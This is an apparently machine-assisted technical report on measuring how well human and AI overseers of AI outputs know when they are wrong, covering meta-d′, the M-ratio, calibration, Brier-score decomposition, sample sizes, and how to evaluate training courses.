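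Fleming's hierarchical Bayesian method assumes that individual M-ratios vary around a group average, and it estimates the average, the spread and the individual values at the same time. It pulls the estimates for people with little usable data towards the average and gives those people less influence on it. The method uses the logarithm of the M-ratio so that halving and doubling count as equally large changes. It produces a probability distribution for the group's M-ratio, from which the tester can report the range that contains 95% of the probability.

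To compare the hierarchical method with fitting each person separately, Fleming simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio was known, and counted how often each method wrongly concluded that the group's M-ratio differed from its true value. Separate fits produced far too many false positives when each person had fewer than about 200 trials, while the hierarchical method kept them under control down to about 50 trials. Separate fits were worst when d′ was low or when people gave nearly all their ratings at one end of the confidence scale.

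The method can detect a difference between small groups if the difference is large enough. Fleming applied it to an experiment in which 7 patients with damage to the front of the brain and 19 healthy people judged which of two patches held more dots. The patients had a lower M-ratio, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

A hierarchical fit works well when the question is about a group and data are limited, as will usually be the case with overseers. It is less suitable for assessing individuals, because each person's estimate partly reflects their colleagues' results. Fleming warns against using an ordinary t-test to compare individual estimates taken from the model, because the test assumes that they are independent. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, points out that individual estimates from separately fitted groups aren't comparable, since each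 group's estimates have been pulled towards a different average.

### Whether the stated numbers are right

Meta-d′ and the type 2 area depend only on the order of the confidence ratings. An overseer could subtract 30 points from every rating without changing either. If an organisation wants to act on the ratings themselves, for example by rechecking every verdict that the overseer gives more than a 10% chance of being wrong, it also needs to measure calibration.

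A *calibration curve* is the simplest way to measure whether overseers know when they are wrong. The tester groups verdicts by stated confidence and plots the share of correct verdicts in each group against that confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the overseer is perfectly calibrated and below it if the overseer is overconfident. The *expected calibration error*, which researchers often use for AI models, reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct verdicts, weighted by group size.

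Small groups make this number unreliable. If ten verdicts each have an 80% chance of being right, the actual share will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average, through luck alone. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so these errors don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated overseer with few verdicts will appear miscalibrated.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Fleming and Lau give a standard way to split it into three parts:

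Brier score = outcome uncertainty + calibration term − resolution

Write a for the overseer's overall accuracy. For each group of verdicts with the same stated confidence, let n be the number of verdicts, f the stated confidence and g the share that were right. With N verdicts in total:

- outcome uncertainty = a(1 − a)
- calibration term = the sum of n(f − g)² over the groups, divided by N
- resolution = the sum of n(g − a)² over the groups, divided by N

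Outcome uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The calibration term penalizes stated confidence that doesn't match how often the verdicts are correct. Forecasters usually call this term *reliability*, but it doesn't measure whether a test gives stable scores. Resolution rewards giving different confidence to correct and incorrect verdicts.

The two overseers from the start of the report, who were both right 80% of the time, show why it helps to split the score. The table compares them with the overseer from this section, assuming "high" meant 95% and "low" meant 80%.

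| | Always 80% | 99% if right, 90% if wrong | 95% or 80% | The same, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| **Brier score** | **0.160** | **0.162** | **0.159** | **0.146** |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.188 | 0.102 | 0 |
| Type 2 area | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

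The first three overseers have almost identical Brier scores, but one's confidence ratings identify none of their errors and another's identify all of them. Ranking them by Brier score alone would miss this difference. Scores from different tests are even harder to compare, because outcome uncertainty is 0.048 for an overseer who is right 95% of the time and 0.160 for one who is right 80% of the time, so everyone's score looks better on an easy test.

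### Recalibrating confidence by formula

The last column of the table requires no effort from the overseer. Of the 68 verdicts given at 95%, 60 were right, which is 88%. Of the 32 given at 80%, 20 were right, which is 62.5%. The tester can convert the old numbers to new ones with a formula:

new confidence = 0.625 + 1.716 × (old confidence − 0.80)

This turns 95% into 88% and 80% into 62.5%. The calibration term falls to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.159 to 0.146. But the verdicts keep the same ranking by confidence, so the type 2 area, meta-d′ and the M-ratio don't change. The second reader would recheck the same 32 verdicts and find the same 12 errors. Any other formula that preserves the ranking would also leave these three measures and the second reader's results unchanged.

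A formula should be tested on new verdicts, because it will look good on the ones used to choose it. It can also fail if the share of flawed outputs changes. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of flaws and wrongly rejects 20% of sound outputs. On a test in which half of the outputs are flawed, 80% of their rejections are right. If only 2% of outputs are flawed at work and the overseer's threshold stays the same, about 8% of their rejections will be right, and more than 99% of their acceptances. A formula from the balanced test would therefore be badly wrong at work. The tester has to recalibrate rejections and acceptances separately, using the share of outputs that are flawed at work or, better, real outcomes.

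With simple high-or-low ratings, the overseer also has to decide what "high" means. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) shows that the best threshold depends on the goal. If the goal is to match high confidence to right verdicts and low confidence to wrong ones as often as possible, an unbiased overseer with a d′ of 2 should say "high" every time, because even their least certain verdicts are more likely to be right than wrong. Identical ratings would be useless for choosing which verdicts to recheck. An instruction such as "say 'high' only if you are at least 90% sure" gives overseers a definite threshold.

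### How stable the scores are

Anyone planning to use the M-ratio to compare overseers or judge a training course needs to know how much it varies by chance. In the worked example, the M-ratio of 0.96 depended on 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts having high confidence. By chance, that count could easily have been 6 or 10, which would have made the M-ratio 1.19 or 0.72. Type 2 measures depend heavily on the wrong verdicts, and a competent overseer doesn't produce many.

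Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition on six large datasets from perceptual experiments. None was clearly better than the M-ratio, and three did about as well: two that apply the same kind of correction to simple correlations, and *meta-noise*, which estimates how much noise gets into the confidence ratings. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, which some researchers prefer to dividing by it, was poor at removing the influence of task performance.

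The M-ratio has small biases. It tends to be slightly lower on easier tasks, which means it overcorrects for difficulty, and Guggenmos found the same tendency in a much larger collection of experiments. It also rises somewhat when people give higher confidence ratings, so a group that only became more confident could seem to have gained insight. Meta-noise has the opposite confidence bias, which makes it a useful second check.

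All 17 measures fell when Rahnev deliberately corrupted some of the confidence ratings. In one dataset, moving confidence one point in the wrong direction on 2% of trials lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. An overseer who sometimes presses the wrong confidence button could therefore score noticeably worse.

The evidence on repeatability is less encouraging, and its terminology is confusing. Guggenmos reports the "test-retest reliability" of the M-ratio, but for the real data this means correlating the results from two interleaved halves of each person's trials. Rahnev points out that this is usually called *split-half reliability*. It measures random error within a test but not changes from one day to the next.

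With fewer than 400 trials in each half, Guggenmos found correlations of 0.6 or less between the two halves of a person's data. One half predicted the other no better than the average of all the other people did. The correlation rose to about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials per person, with about 80% of answers correct. In simulations where people were right 60% of the time, 400 to 600 trials gave a correlation of only about 0.4.

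Rahnev found much higher split-half correlations than Guggenmos did, averaging 0.86 across all the measures for 100 trials and 0.42 for 50. Rahnev attributes the difference to Guggenmos including many experiments that mixed different conditions, while the newer analysis took one condition at a time. That probably accounts for part of the gap. But if random error alone limited the correlation, doubling the number of trials should raise it from 0.42 to about 0.60, not 0.86. It seems safer to treat 100 trials as a bare minimum, as Rahnev does.

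Only one of Rahnev's datasets, with 70 people tested over six days, could show whether scores last from one day to another. They mostly didn't:

| Trials per day | Day-to-day reliability of the M-ratio |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.42 |

For comparison, the reliability of d′ was 0.84 with 400 trials, and the reliability of people's average confidence was above 0.86 with any number of trials. A reliability of 0.42 means that an overseer who scores higher than another today would do so again on another day only about 64% of the time (chance is 50%). With 100 trials, this falls to about 57%.

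Some uncorrected measures were more reliable from day to day than the M-ratio, but perhaps only because they partly measure d′, which is stable. The M-ratio's poor reliability could reflect real changes in people's insight as well as random error. Whatever the cause, a manager shouldn't base a lasting judgement about someone on a single day's score.

Reviewing AI outputs is slower than these experiments, in which a trial takes seconds. At five minutes per output, 400 verdicts would take more than 33 hours. More accurate overseers need even more verdicts to produce the same number of errors. An overseer who is right 80% of the time makes 80 errors in 400 verdicts, but one who is right 95% of the time would need 1,600 verdicts to make as many. Rahnev left out people with accuracy above 95% or below 60%, because their scores can be unstable. So a test of confidence has to be hard enough for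 overseers to make many errors.

Collecting the answer and the confidence rating in a single response may make the measurement more reliable. Guggenmos found an average split-half correlation of 0.83 in experiments that did this, compared with 0.51 in experiments where people rated their confidence afterwards. These were different experiments, so another difference between them may explain the gap. Still, testers can easily record an explicit verdict and a confidence rating together by giving overseers one row of buttons running from "accept, certain" to "reject, certain".

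### Choosing a measure

A hierarchical fit can give a reasonable estimate of a group's average M-ratio from twenty overseers who give 100 verdicts each. This is a realistic amount of work, at a little over eight hours per person. The same number of overseers can also be used to test whether one way of displaying AI outputs leads to a higher M-ratio than another. If each person uses both displays, they need to give 100 verdicts with each, but low day-to-day reliability is less of a problem because the comparison doesn't depend on stable differences between people.

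Over 100 verdicts, the overseer in the example had an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 18 percentage points. That is enough evidence to tell this person that they were overconfident on the test, but not that they have better or worse insight than a colleague.

| Purpose | Measure | Verdicts needed per overseer |
|---|---|---|
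| Deciding whether low confidence should trigger a second check | Type 2 area, or the share of errors a recheck finds | About 100, pooled over several overseers |
| Comparing groups or displays when d′ differs | M-ratio with a hierarchical fit | At least 50, preferably 100 or more |
| Comparing individual overseers | M-ratio | At least 400, spread over several days |
| Acting on stated probabilities | Calibration curve and calibration term | Enough for dozens at each confidence level |
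| Telling one overseer whether they are overconfident | Average confidence minus accuracy | About 100 |

The type 2 area is also the better choice when overseers have more than two options, such as accept, reject or escalate, since meta-d′ needs a two-way decision. The type 2 area doesn't assume normal distributions, and *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* describes it as robust to modest trial counts. Anyone who uses it to compare groups should also report d′, so readers can see whether the group with more apparent insight was just better at the task.

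## How well people and AI systems know when they are wrong

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, measured meta-d′ in 295 people who judged whether faces were real or computer-generated. Each person saw 80 images, half of them of real faces. Each face came with a prediction, which some participants believed came from an AI system and others from a human. The researchers had made up the predictions, and half were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

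| Supposed source of guidance | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AI | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The paper's d′ measures how well people told right guidance from wrong, although the paper describes it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. A hit is a correct answer after right guidance, and a false alarm is a wrong answer after wrong guidance. People rejected 57% of the wrong guidance and 24% of the right guidance, so they leaned towards accepting guidance. The mix-up makes little difference to the M-ratio, because 66% accuracy on the faces, without a bias towards either answer, would also give a d′ of about 0.84.

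Pearson and colleagues seem far too generous in concluding from the positive meta-d′ values that people could reflect on their judgements effectively. If someone with a d′ of 0.87 used all their evidence when rating confidence, they would give a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 64% of the time. With a meta-d′ of 0.13, they would do so about 52% of the time, and chance is 50%. Estimates from 80 answers per person are noisy, but the 95% intervals for both groups have an upper limit of 0.18, which still implies an M-ratio of only about 0.2.

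The guidance may have caused some of this. People were right 64% of the time when they followed it and 70% of the time when they went against it, so anyone who felt surer because the guidance agreed with them was surer of their less reliable answers. The study didn't test this explanation. Few organisations would deploy an AI that is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, and with a better AI, agreement would be a good reason for confidence.

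### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

In a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this shift could persist after they stopped working with the AI. For most people, the shift could make their confidence less well calibrated. Poor calibration was associated with inappropriate reliance on the AI and worse joint decisions.

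Some of this shift in a person's confidence is reasonable while the AI is giving advice, because agreement from a confident and reliable adviser is evidence that the person is right. Once the AI is no longer advising, its past confidence is weak evidence of whether the person is right about a new case.

The drift could be a serious problem for an organisation that rechecks only low-confidence verdicts. If the AI is confident about a mistake and the overseer accepts it with similar confidence, the mistake won't be rechecked. But the finding concerns calibration, which can get worse without any change in meta-d′. A tester could find out whether metacognitive sensitivity also falls by measuring meta-d′ both when the AI's confidence is shown and when it is hidden.

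### When a less accurate AI is the better adviser

ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers argue in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that an AI's confidence can also help people, sometimes more than extra accuracy would. The paper by Chen and colleagues on AI overseers has the same main title.

Suppose a person working alone is right 55% of the time. One AI is right 66% of the time, but its confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The person's best strategy is to copy it every time, which gives an accuracy of 66%. A second AI is right only 55% of the time, but it is always confident when right and unsure when wrong. The person can copy its confident answers and use their own judgement for the rest, which gives 55% + 45% × 55%, or about 80%.

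Li and Steyvers's model extends this to AIs whose confidence is informative but imperfect. The person compares their own chance of being right with the AI's chance of being right at its stated confidence, and goes with whichever is higher. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy. Let s be the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The type 2 area is then Φ(s/√2), and:

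joint accuracy = h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + s)] + a[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]/s − s/2

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person doesn't follow because the AI's confidence is too low, and Φ(r + s) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first part of the formula covers cases where people use their own judgement, and the second covers cases where they take a right answer from the AI.

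A less accurate AI is the better adviser whenever this formula gives it the higher joint accuracy. This can happen only if the person's own judgement adds useful information. If that judgement is nearly worthless, the person does best by always copying the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

To test the model, Li and Steyvers asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in a three-second animation of moving dots. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The predictions below come from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

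| AI's accuracy | AI's type 2 area | People alone | Predicted with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The 55%-accurate AI helped people more than any of the 66%-accurate ones except the one whose confidence was equally good. People came surprisingly close to the model's predictions, even though the model assumes they know exactly what the AI's confidence means and use it perfectly. Seeing the correct answer after every trial probably helped them, but overseers seldom get that feedback.

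The formula also assumes that people are as accurate on the cases where the AI is unsure as on other cases. But a contract clause that confuses the AI may confuse the reviewer too. If the person in the first example were right only 40% of the time on those cases, joint accuracy would fall from 80% to 73%, which is still better than copying the more accurate AI.

The trade-off may not come up often. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on a reading-comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and type 2 area. The more accurate model usually also had the more informative confidence, as signal detection theory predicts. But there were exceptions, including three versions of Llama with low accuracy and a high type 2 area, so it is worth measuring both before choosing a model.

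### Telling people how informative the AI's confidence is

In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI should also report how well its confidence has separated its right answers from its wrong ones in the past. Their article contains no new data and builds on an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs of people looked for the odd one out among faint striped patches and discussed their disagreements. When both people were about equally good at the task, they did better together than either did alone, and a model in which they shared their confidence explained the results well. When one person was much better than the other, combining their judgements made performance worse. Later work found that pairs gained more when their members' confidence was more informative.

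Lee and colleagues recognise that telling a doctor "this AI has a meta-d′ of 3.2" won't help much. They suggest showing sensitivity on a thermometer-like display, from none to high, or having users watch two AIs for five to ten minutes, one with informative confidence and one without. They also suggest that users may find the M-ratio easier to interpret, because its ideal value is 1. But the M-ratio could mislead people, since an AI that is barely better than guessing can have an M-ratio of 1. A doctor deciding whether to follow a diagnosis would learn more from how often the AI is right at the confidence level it reported.

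Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested something close to Lee and colleagues' proposal. In two experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw the answer and confidence of an artificial adviser and gave a final answer. Each person worked with seven advisers:

- one 20 percentage points more accurate than the person, and one 20 points less accurate
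- one 20 points more confident on average, and one 20 points less confident
- one whose confidence was highly informative, and one whose confidence was useless
- one that matched the person in all three respects

In the first experiment, people had to learn what each adviser was like from feedback. In the second, they also saw numbers and a graph showing the adviser's and their own accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity.

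Advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. Zonca and colleagues compared people's accuracy with that of a Bayesian model that made the best use of the same information. People fell furthest short of the model with the best advisers. They were 12 points below it in the first experiment and 10 in the second with the more accurate adviser, and 8 and 6 points below with the adviser whose confidence was highly informative.

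The extra information helped people recognise which advisers had informative confidence, which they had failed to do from feedback alone. But it didn't significantly improve their overall use of advice. In both experiments, they moved on average only about 35% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were and moving halfway would have been best. They gave too little weight to the adviser's confidence on particular trials and too much to the adviser's general confidence. People might therefore understand a display like the one Lee and colleagues propose but change little about how they use advice.

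People whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely came closer to the best use of advice, even after controlling for accuracy. Zonca and colleagues measured this metacognitive skill with a simple correlation instead of meta-d′, but a measure that corrects for task performance gave the same result. Overconfident people used advice less well.

The relationship was modest. A person one standard deviation above average in metacognitive sensitivity was about 0.04 closer to the ideal weighting, on a scale where 1 is the whole distance between the two answers. It is also only a correlation, and paying close attention may improve both confidence ratings and use of advice, so training people's confidence might not improve how they use advice.

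### Handing cases over to the AI

Self-knowledge should matter most when people can choose which cases to leave to the AI. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI. Some experts first received explanations of how the AI made its predictions. Their confidence then matched their performance more closely and, to some extent, varied more with it. They also delegated more often and more effectively.

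This happened only when the explanation showed that the AI's reasoning differed from the expert's, and it worked by lowering the expert's confidence. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting overconfidence, a metacognitive bias. A less overconfident group might not have benefited, and some experts could lose confidence even in tasks they did well.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that overconfidence was the main problem in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own evidence than because they underrated the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people, who were shown the AI's prediction.

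Under that policy, nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes, so the policy depends on the AI being much less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. An organisation would have to check this on its own cases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one of the AI overseers, Qwen3, was not much less confident when it was wrong.

### Language models judging their own answers

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task.

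The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings were informative but fell short of the ideal. These values are far higher than those in the face study, but the tasks are too different to conclude that language models have better insight than people. The values also don't show how well a model would judge its own verdicts on a long report or a code change.

Correcting for d′ changes how the tasks and models compare. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the type 2 area differed between tasks because it rose and fell with d′, while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher area than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. DeepSeek's ratings on sentiment are still more useful for deciding whose answers to recheck.

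The models also changed their thresholds when the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's threshold (c) was below −0.6 or above 0.6, depending on which answer was risky. An organisation can probably adjust an AI overseer's threshold by describing the risks in the prompt. It should then remeasure the overseer's sensitivity (d′), because GPT-5's d′ differed by as much as 41% between versions of the prompt.

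### Where meta-d′ strains with language models

Meta-d′ needs a two-way decision, such as accept or reject. An AI overseer makes one, but a chatbot that answers "Which river runs through Vienna?" does not. Some researchers apply meta-d′ to such answers by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item and the model's confidence as its response. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this fails because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 for any model. The remaining differences mostly reflect unequal widths of the curves for right and wrong answers.

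Cacioli had used the M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and has since replaced it with a measure from information theory:

information captured = I(correctness; confidence)/H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence rating removes. The ratio I/H is 0 if the rating is useless and 1 if it identifies every error. For four small open models answering trivia questions, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.30.

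A second correction showed that scoring errors can look like differences in how well models know when they are wrong. Cacioli's automatic scorer often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers. After the scorer was fixed, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative.

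*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still cites Cacioli's older finding that the type 2 area and the M-ratio rank models in exactly opposite orders. It also cites Cacioli's advice to prefer models with a high M-ratio when confidence matters. That advice would be doubtful even if the ranking had held up, because the model with the higher M-ratio can still have the lower meta-d′.

Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, used meta-d′ to choose between the answers of two AI models. The models were image classifiers and models that link images to text, not chatbots. For each image, a learning algorithm used both models' current confidence and their meta-d′ over a recent window of 100 images to pick one model's answer. After 1,000 images, this method was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better model in each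 of four pairs of classifiers. For the two pairs of image-and-text models, the gains after 4,000 images were 0.1 and 1.0 points.

It isn't clear how much of this came from meta-d′. The algorithm also received the current confidence ratings, and the main results compare it only with single models, not with a version that lacked meta-d′. The images belonged to more than two categories, which raises Cacioli's objection, and 100 trials is very few for a stable estimate. The method also needs the right answer after every image, which an overseer of new work won't have.

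Another difficulty is that language models tend to repeat a few confidence values. Cacioli cites a study in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, Mistral used essentially only two of the five ratings on one task. Meta-d′ can handle a coarse scale in principle, but the estimate may then depend on very few verdicts.

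Suppose an AI overseer gives 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and rates its confidence at 95 for 970 verdicts and 80 for the other 30. Nearly everything the tester learns about its confidence comes from those 30. Even if half of them are wrong, a second reader who checks all 30 will find only 15 of the 100 errors, and the ratings won't help the reader choose which of the other 970 to check.

A finer scale won't necessarily fix this, since a model can keep using the same round numbers. The choice of scale can also change the result. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) set out to measure this effect with meta-d′. Servajean and Servajean cite evidence that even moving from a 0–10 scale to a 0–20 scale affects the M-ratio. Testers should therefore compare models only on the same scale.

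Researchers can instead calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words (or parts of words) in its answer. This gives a continuous measure, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure the same thing as a stated rating. Cacioli calls it a measure of fluency, which partly reflects how predictable the wording is. A test based on word probabilities therefore doesn't show whether the percentages that users see are informative.

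Repeated runs cause a different problem. Giving a language model the same 100 items ten times takes little effort, but it doesn't produce 1,000 independent verdicts. If verdicts on the same item have a correlation of 0.8, the standard correction for clustered data divides the 1,000 verdicts by 1 + 9 × 0.8, making them equivalent to about 122 independent ones. Servajean and Servajean largely avoided this problem by using thousands of different sentences, each in a new conversation.

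Repeated runs can provide confidence ratings. If an AI overseer rejects an output in six runs out of ten, the split suggests that its verdict is uncertain, even if it rates its confidence at 95 every time. But a model can make the same mistake in all ten runs, so the tester has to check this measure against known errors, like any other confidence measure.

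## Checking whether training improved judgement or only caution

A training course can lead overseers to catch more flaws without making them better at telling flawed work from sound work. Suppose reviewers caught 60% of flawed outputs before a course and 80% afterwards. If their false-alarm rate also rose from 10% to 24%, their d′ stayed at about 1.5, and they only became more willing to reject outputs. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, their d′ rose to about 2.1.

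| | Before | After, more false alarms | After, same false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy if half of outputs are flawed | 75% | 78% | 85% |
| Accuracy if 2% are flawed | 89% | 76% | 90% |

On a test where half the outputs are flawed, accuracy goes up even when d′ doesn't, so the course looks successful by that measure too. At work, where perhaps 2% of outputs are flawed, the more suspicious reviewers would catch four more flawed outputs per 1,000 and reject about 137 more sound ones.

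The organisation might still want this shift. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the course moved these reviewers closer to the best threshold for a job where 20% of outputs are flawed, but further from the best threshold for a job where 2% are.

A lower c doesn't prove that reviewers became more suspicious, though. In the last column, c also falls, even though reviewers reject exactly as much sound work as before. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when d′ rises. An evaluator should look at the false-alarm rate as well as c.

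We can conclude that training improved detection only if d′ rises more in trained people than in similar untrained people, on outputs that neither group has seen before. The M-ratio must show the same result before we can conclude that self-knowledge improved, and its rise must not come from people simply giving higher or lower confidence ratings than before.

### The same problem with confidence

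Suppose an overconfident group gets 75 of 100 verdicts right. They give 95% confidence to 50 verdicts, of which 42 are right, and 85% to the other 50, of which 33 are right. After a course on overconfidence, they lower every rating by 15 percentage points, to 80% and 70%. Their average confidence now matches their accuracy, and their Brier score improves from 0.204 to 0.181.

Their metacognitive sensitivity hasn't changed, though, because the ratings are still in the same order. The 50 less confident verdicts still contain 17 of the 25 errors.

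The new habit could also do harm on easier work, where the same people might be right 95% of the time and say "90%". If they take off 15 points there too, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 20. A test with only hard items would miss this, because lower confidence helps on all of them.

| Change, compared with a control group | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
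| d′ up | Better at telling flawed from sound work | Whether the later items were easier |
| c lower, d′ unchanged | Readier to reject | Whether the new threshold suits the job |
| M-ratio up, d′ unchanged | More of the evidence reaches the confidence rating | Whether average confidence rose too |
| Type 2 area and d′ up, M-ratio unchanged | Better at the task, with no extra self-knowledge | Whether readers of the results see d′ as well |
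| Confidence lower and better calibrated, M-ratio unchanged | Less overconfident | Whether confidence rises where it was too low |

### How to design the evaluation

A training study needs a control group because scores change for many reasons besides training. In *Face matching and metacognition* (Kramer, 2023), 220 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Midway through, about half read 15 slides on comparing faces feature by feature, with special attention to ears and facial marks, and the others read 15 slides on conflict resolution. The trained group's d′ stayed at about 1.12, while the control group's fell from 1.23 to 1.03.

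Without the control group, the results would suggest that the course did nothing. But the difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant for d′ (though not for percent correct), so the slides might have held off fatigue or boredom. Alternatively, the control group may have started unusually high by chance. Kramer concludes that the course failed to improve face matching, and found no sign that it changed how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

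The control group should also have a task that seems worthwhile. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) cites an older experiment in which people who received feedback on their confidence were markedly more enthusiastic than those who didn't, and this enthusiasm alone could have improved their results.

The final test needs new items, since people may remember the old ones or have looked up the answers. The new items must be as hard as the old ones. Kramer used two halves of an existing test that were known to be equally difficult, and randomised which half people took first. An organisation can try out its items on other staff, make two sets with similar hit and false-alarm rates, and give each set first to half of the participants.

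For confidence training, it also helps to hold accuracy constant, because even the M-ratio doesn't completely remove the influence of task performance. Laboratory experiments do this by making the task harder whenever someone does well. That method would hide the benefit of a course meant to raise d′, so evaluators of such a course should use matched sets of items instead.

Both tests need enough sound outputs to measure false alarms. Suppose each person judges 20 flawed and 20 sound outputs before the course and as many afterwards, with rates like those in the first column of the table at the start. The evaluator then needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 in d′. Detecting an equal shift in c takes only about 20 people in each group, because tests measure c more precisely than d′. Both group sizes must be larger if some people benefit more than others.

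Some of the tasks should be ones on which people are underconfident. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, used such a task with 116 people, who had to remember where to drag numbered circles on a screen. One group predicted their score before each of nine practice trials and learned afterwards whether the prediction was too high or too low. The control group underestimated their memory, while the trained group showed no significant bias. This training can't have worked by teaching people to lower their confidence, because they needed to raise it.

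The evaluator should also check whether people make better decisions. Engeler and Gilbert's participants could earn full points by relying on memory or fewer points by setting reminders. After training, people judged their memory correctly but still set more reminders than was worthwhile. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, ran experiments with 164 and 416 people. Five practice trials of prediction with feedback improved both calibration and the choice of when to use reminders, while prediction alone was ineffective. The study also added a bonus for good scores and a more sensitive measure of people's choices, and either could explain why it found an effect that the earlier study didn't. For overseers, the equivalent decision is which verdicts to send to a second reader.

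Finally, some participants should take the test weeks later, without any tests in between, because repeated testing can itself prolong an effect, as it seems to have done in research on misinformation games.

### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

*Bad News* is a browser game in which the player builds a following by spreading fake news. It takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19, supported by the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. Both games are based on "inoculation", the idea that a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist stronger doses later.

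Researchers tested the games by asking people, before and after playing, to rate how reliable or manipulative news items were. Ratings usually worsened more for false items than for true ones, and the researchers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

Shifting the threshold alone can change the hit rate more than the false-alarm rate, because ROC curves are bowed. In the example at the start, the suspicious reviewers rejected 20 percentage points more of the flawed outputs and only 14 points more of the sound ones, with no change in d′.

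*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five papers on the two games. It used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well people told true news from false, and a separate index to measure response bias. It then combined the before-and-after changes from eight groups that played one of the games and five control groups, most of which played Tetris.

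| Change, in standard deviations | Game players | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Readiness to call news false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The games made people more suspicious of news in general, and the analysis found no clear gain in telling true news from false. However, the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the first difference, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The paper's title, which says that the games "do not improve" discrimination, is therefore too strong.

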